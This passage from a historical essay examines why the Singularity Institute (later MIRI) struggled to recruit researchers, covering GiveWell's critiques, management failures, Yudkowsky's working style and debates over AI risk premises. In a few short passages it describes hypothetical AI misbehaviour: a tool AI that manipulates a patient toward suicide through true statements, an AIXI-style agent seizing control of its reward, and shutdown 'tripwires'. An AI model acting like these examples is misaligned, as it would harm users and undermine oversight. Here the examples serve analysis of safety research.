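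Flare and OpenCog had both brought in programmers, but the institute withdrew from each project and lost its connection with them. A newcomer in 2011 would have struggled to guess what the institute would be doing in two years. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Vassar wanted to set up a "Persistent Problems Group" in which recognised experts would make sense of research on subjects such as diet, partly to show that some people are better than others at making sense of the world. According to Murray, the group would also employ promising young scientists full-time to do experiments. Neither project required a programmer, and the second was only distantly connected with AI.

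Each change of direction made the previous recruits less useful. Somebody chosen for skill with compilers in 2001 was unlikely to be the right person to work on Löb's theorem in 2009. Changing direction is still reasonable when the old direction is wrong, and Karnofsky said he completely understood it. A team that kept working on Flare out of loyalty would not have helped with the theory of Friendliness.

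### Credibility and the GiveWell interviews

Karnofsky first gave a public opinion of the institute in June 2010, on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2010). He didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he was open to changing his mind and planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit.

At the interview the following February, he agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's survival and that a Friendly AI, if somebody could build it first, would be enormously good. But he was "a pretty long way from sold" on both the team and the approach. The institute claimed rare insight, and he thought people with rare insight ought to be able to turn it into something outsiders would recognise, such as patents, successful products or publications in a relevant field. The institute's publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of doubtful relevance.

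Karnofsky was asking on behalf of donors, but a mathematician thinking of joining would have had the same questions and found the same lack of answers. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals and gain more prestigious affiliations. They were less sure about patents and products, because general knowledge about building AGI might help someone else build a dangerous one first. Karnofsky replied that they could work in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, which would bring them money, prestige and a real test of their abilities.

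Karnofsky's speech recognition example probably asked too much. Large companies competed in that field, and the institute was a handful of theorists. Failing to beat those companies would have been little evidence about its theory of Friendliness. In their conversation that May, Tallinn compared the institute's work to looking for the cure to a terminal disease and saw no reason why the cure should have to be useful for something else. Karnofsky was still right that the institute needed to produce something a stranger could check, and a few good mathematics papers would have been enough.

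Muehlhauser had once thought so too. In March 2011, before he was an intern, he wrote a post urging the institute to publish in mainstream journals, partly because this would help other clever researchers understand the problems and perhaps solve them. He changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area. Journals took between four months and two years, authors spent dozens of hours adjusting papers to suit them, and more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts anyway. These are good reasons for a group that already has its researchers, but his earlier argument had been about reaching new ones.

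Tallinn defended the staff from personal experience, saying that as someone who had programmed for most of his life, he could "vouch" that they were very intelligent and deeply immersed in the problems. The institute's staff said he had spent several days going round the Bay Area looking for somebody with a good rebuttal of its ideas, and had found nobody. His defence carries some weight because he had nothing to gain by being wrong. But he also said that he knew little about the institute's research, and that its most important contribution was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. His evidence supports the staff's intelligence and concern, but it doesn't address Karnofsky's doubt about whether they could produce results.

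Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and was more sceptical. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they imagined, and their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

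Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met gave another answer to doubts about the team. They argued that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. This reasoning makes the quality of the staff almost irrelevant, since any group has an infinitesimal chance. The staff had rejected the argument in the 2011 interview.

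### How the institute was run

The next year Karnofsky (2012) published a much longer critique on LessWrong. He saw no specific evidence that the institute's people were suited to its tasks, and thought that giving it money at that point was probably worse for its mission than withholding it. He considered its output per person low and believed the core staff spent most of their time on things unconnected with its purpose. He also cited a 2009 theft of $118,803, which was more than a fifth of the institute's $541,080 budget that year and over three years of Salamon's salary. To him the theft showed a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both.

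Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, before it was published and agreed with most of what it said about the institute's past competence. In the comments, he wrote that the institute had "been in bad shape for more than a decade" but was improving quickly. For example, it had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them. He had no management experience and worked by reading what experts said about a problem, asking people who had solved it, and doing what they told him. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice.

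Yudkowsky at first said that the improvements could not have happened without more funding, but Muehlhauser pointed out that many of them had cost very little. Yudkowsky then said he had known that he could not run the organisation himself, and had hoped that other people would run it while he worked on the theory or wrote his essays, but they had not succeeded either. He said donations had kept the institute going long enough for it to take a risk on Muehlhauser.

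The bad management directly affected recruitment. One person wrote in the same discussion that when they first offered to help the organisation itself, they were told they were "too competent" and should do something more useful, such as starting another business. Another described the Visiting Fellows program as partly a way to find replacements for the existing managers. The first person had never heard of this purpose and suspected it had been made up afterwards. Since two people close to the program disagreed about this, the visitors probably didn't know they were candidates for those jobs.

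A commenter with experience of other charities, including two connected with Wikipedia, thought that none of this was unusual, because small groups of enthusiasts often take years to become properly run organisations and then feel stupid about how long it took. This is a good defence of the people, but it doesn't address concerns about the money, and some readers were not reassured. One of them, replying to Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, had looked with a friend, an accounting student, for an outside audit of the institute's accounts. They found none, and the friend said he would never donate to an organisation without one.

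Poor management does not fully explain why so few were found or kept. A well-run office would have kept the money and answered the volunteers, but someone would still have had to decide what the researchers should do, and that depended on Yudkowsky.

### Working with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky said in 2009 that he wanted a very small group, and in practice he worked closely on the theory with only one person at a time. He did this most successfully with Herreshoff. In the 2012 discussion he said he had managed it by "turning my back on everything else" to get a year's work done. If working with one gifted student took all his attention, it is hard to see how he would have worked with ten. Wilson, Goertzel and most of the visiting fellows worked on other things.

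Yudkowsky's standing on LessWrong may have made it harder to find people who would argue with him, and a theorist whose mistakes might be irreversible needs colleagues who will speak up. In the same discussion, he misremembered an incident from the site's history. A regular who remembered it correctly wanted to remind him but decided against it, even though the matter was unimportant. Wei Dai did correct him, and Yudkowsky immediately retracted his comment and thanked Dai. When Dai wondered whether Yudkowsky knew how strongly his criticism affected people, the answer, evidently from Yudkowsky, was that he had trouble accepting how much harder he could hit people now that he had status.

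Yudkowsky also does not seem to have objected to dissent. He voted for Karnofsky's post as soon as he saw it, and it became the most highly voted in LessWrong's history. The institute had also just put a former intern in charge. As one commenter noted, very few established organisations would have given up that much control. Yudkowsky may have worked with so few people because little of the problem was in a form that he could share.

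### People who understood the argument and disagreed

Some of the people best placed to help had considered the institute's premises and rejected them. In October 2010 Goertzel objected to what he called the "Scary Idea", that anybody who makes real progress towards AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear written argument for it, so he put one together from what the institute's supporters said:

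1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI whose values are only roughly like ours may soon have no respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce something that does not respect people's right to exist.

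Goertzel found the first of these plausible. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but expected one only after gradual progress had produced an AI that was plainly as intelligent as a very clever human. He also doubted that anybody could prove a real AI safe, because a proof about a computer depends on physics that scientists may revise, "safety" is hard to turn into a precise goal, and an intelligent system with limited computing power will probably be somewhat unpredictable. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, and study how they behaved.

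Goertzel pointed out that the institute's researchers did no practical AGI work because they believed the Scary Idea. This made recruiting harder, since programmers who shared his view had no reason to join a group that would not let them build anything, and those who shared the institute's view had no program to write. After describing his own project, Goertzel had also received many hostile comments from people influenced by the institute. He wrote that Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil knew the institute's ideas well and did not accept the Scary Idea either.

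In 2012 Karnofsky challenged the same premises on different grounds. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback, so switching on an AI would carry a more than 90 per cent chance of disaster even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that it was Friendly. He preferred what he called a tool, such as Google Maps, which works out many routes, scores them and shows the best, but does not drive the car. In an email to Tallinn, he had described a more general tool that would predict the outcome of each possible action, score that outcome by what the user wants, and report the action with the highest score. He complained that the institute had published practically nothing to explain why an AGI could not work this way.

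Yudkowsky replied that the difficulties were hidden in the program's parts. No computer can check every possible action, so the program needs a cleverer way to search, and that method determines which plans it finds. Its explanations are also a problem. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program scores its reports by accuracy and result. It might truthfully tell the patient that he will soon die, because it predicts that he will then kill himself, which would remove the disease at no cost. Somebody would have to notice this in the mathematics before anyone switched the program on.

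Yudkowsky described a Friendly AI programmer as someone who can look at a mathematical design and see what it would do in the real world. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent. Someone with the right skill can see from the equations that such an agent would try to seize control of its own reward. Yudkowsky would want a team with mostly the same mix of talents to build a tool AI.

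This is the clearest description of the job that Yudkowsky had given, and a reader could immediately try the skill on AIXI. It appeared in 2012, about ten years after the seed AI programmer page, which described at length the kind of person he wanted but barely mentioned this ability. Yudkowsky reasonably said that nobody could answer every suggestion in advance, because famous researchers had proposed many different "obvious" solutions and almost none of them was Karnofsky's. But an able recruit who shared Karnofsky's objection had to take the answer on trust or go elsewhere. Karnofsky thought the institute was too selective in hiring because it looked for people who shared its preconceptions, and the lack of published answers had much the same effect.

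Muehlhauser's reply was more conciliatory about the organisation than about its cause. He argued that the case for studying AI risk did not depend on a hard takeoff, and that the small pool of possible researchers was one of the difficulties of the work itself. He thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one, because it already had supporters, donors and staff. As evidence of the institute's ability he listed Yudkowsky's essays, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and the Singularity Summit, which had shown by 2012 that it could attract an audience. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but found them insufficient.

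### What happened when the obstacles changed

MIRI removed some of these obstacles over the next few years, which gives a rough test of how much each had mattered.

| Obstacle | After 2012 |
|---|---|
| Forbidding invitation | Open applications for workshops from 2013 |
| Low pay, little money | Projected budget of about $6.8 million for 2020 |
| No defined problem | Papers, problem descriptions and a study guide from 2013 |
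| Changing plans | Mathematics in 2013, engineering from 2017, policy and communication by 2024 |
| Secrecy | More publication in 2013, private research by default from 2018 |
| Poor administration | Muehlhauser's reforms, from 2011 |
| Dependence on Yudkowsky | Reduced at workshops, though he still judged much of the work |
| Other employers | Stronger competition, as AI companies and other safety groups grew |
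| Disagreement about premises | Remained |

Recruitment improved in two stages. The first came with the workshops of 2013, which drew more than two hundred serious applications although MIRI had hardly any jobs to offer. People could now read about the problems, apply to attend for a week and find out what the work was like. This is the best evidence that the lack of a defined problem had mattered, and that many able people could have been reached earlier. It isn't conclusive, because Yudkowsky's essays and fiction had been gaining readers for years, and a similar invitation in 2005 would have reached far fewer people.

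The workshops also show that people could do good work without Yudkowsky's full attention, or even a job at MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano was still developing the probability result from the November 2012 workshop in October 2013, although he was not a full-time MIRI employee. By then MIRI was attracting mathematicians even though Yudkowsky had not finished describing the open problems.

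In the second stage, between 2018 and early 2020, MIRI had much more money and hired engineers while keeping its new research private. Secrecy therefore did not prevent it from hiring good engineers, at least once it could pay them and had a public record of earlier work. In 2004 the institute was also secretive but had no such record. Changing plans did not prevent recruitment either, since MIRI hired these engineers for a programme that was itself a change of plan.

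These hires did not have to meet the 2009 standard or all six of Muehlhauser's requirements, so their number is weak evidence of how rare it was to meet those criteria. Money and a better organisation had allowed MIRI to hire a team, but the team did not find a solution.
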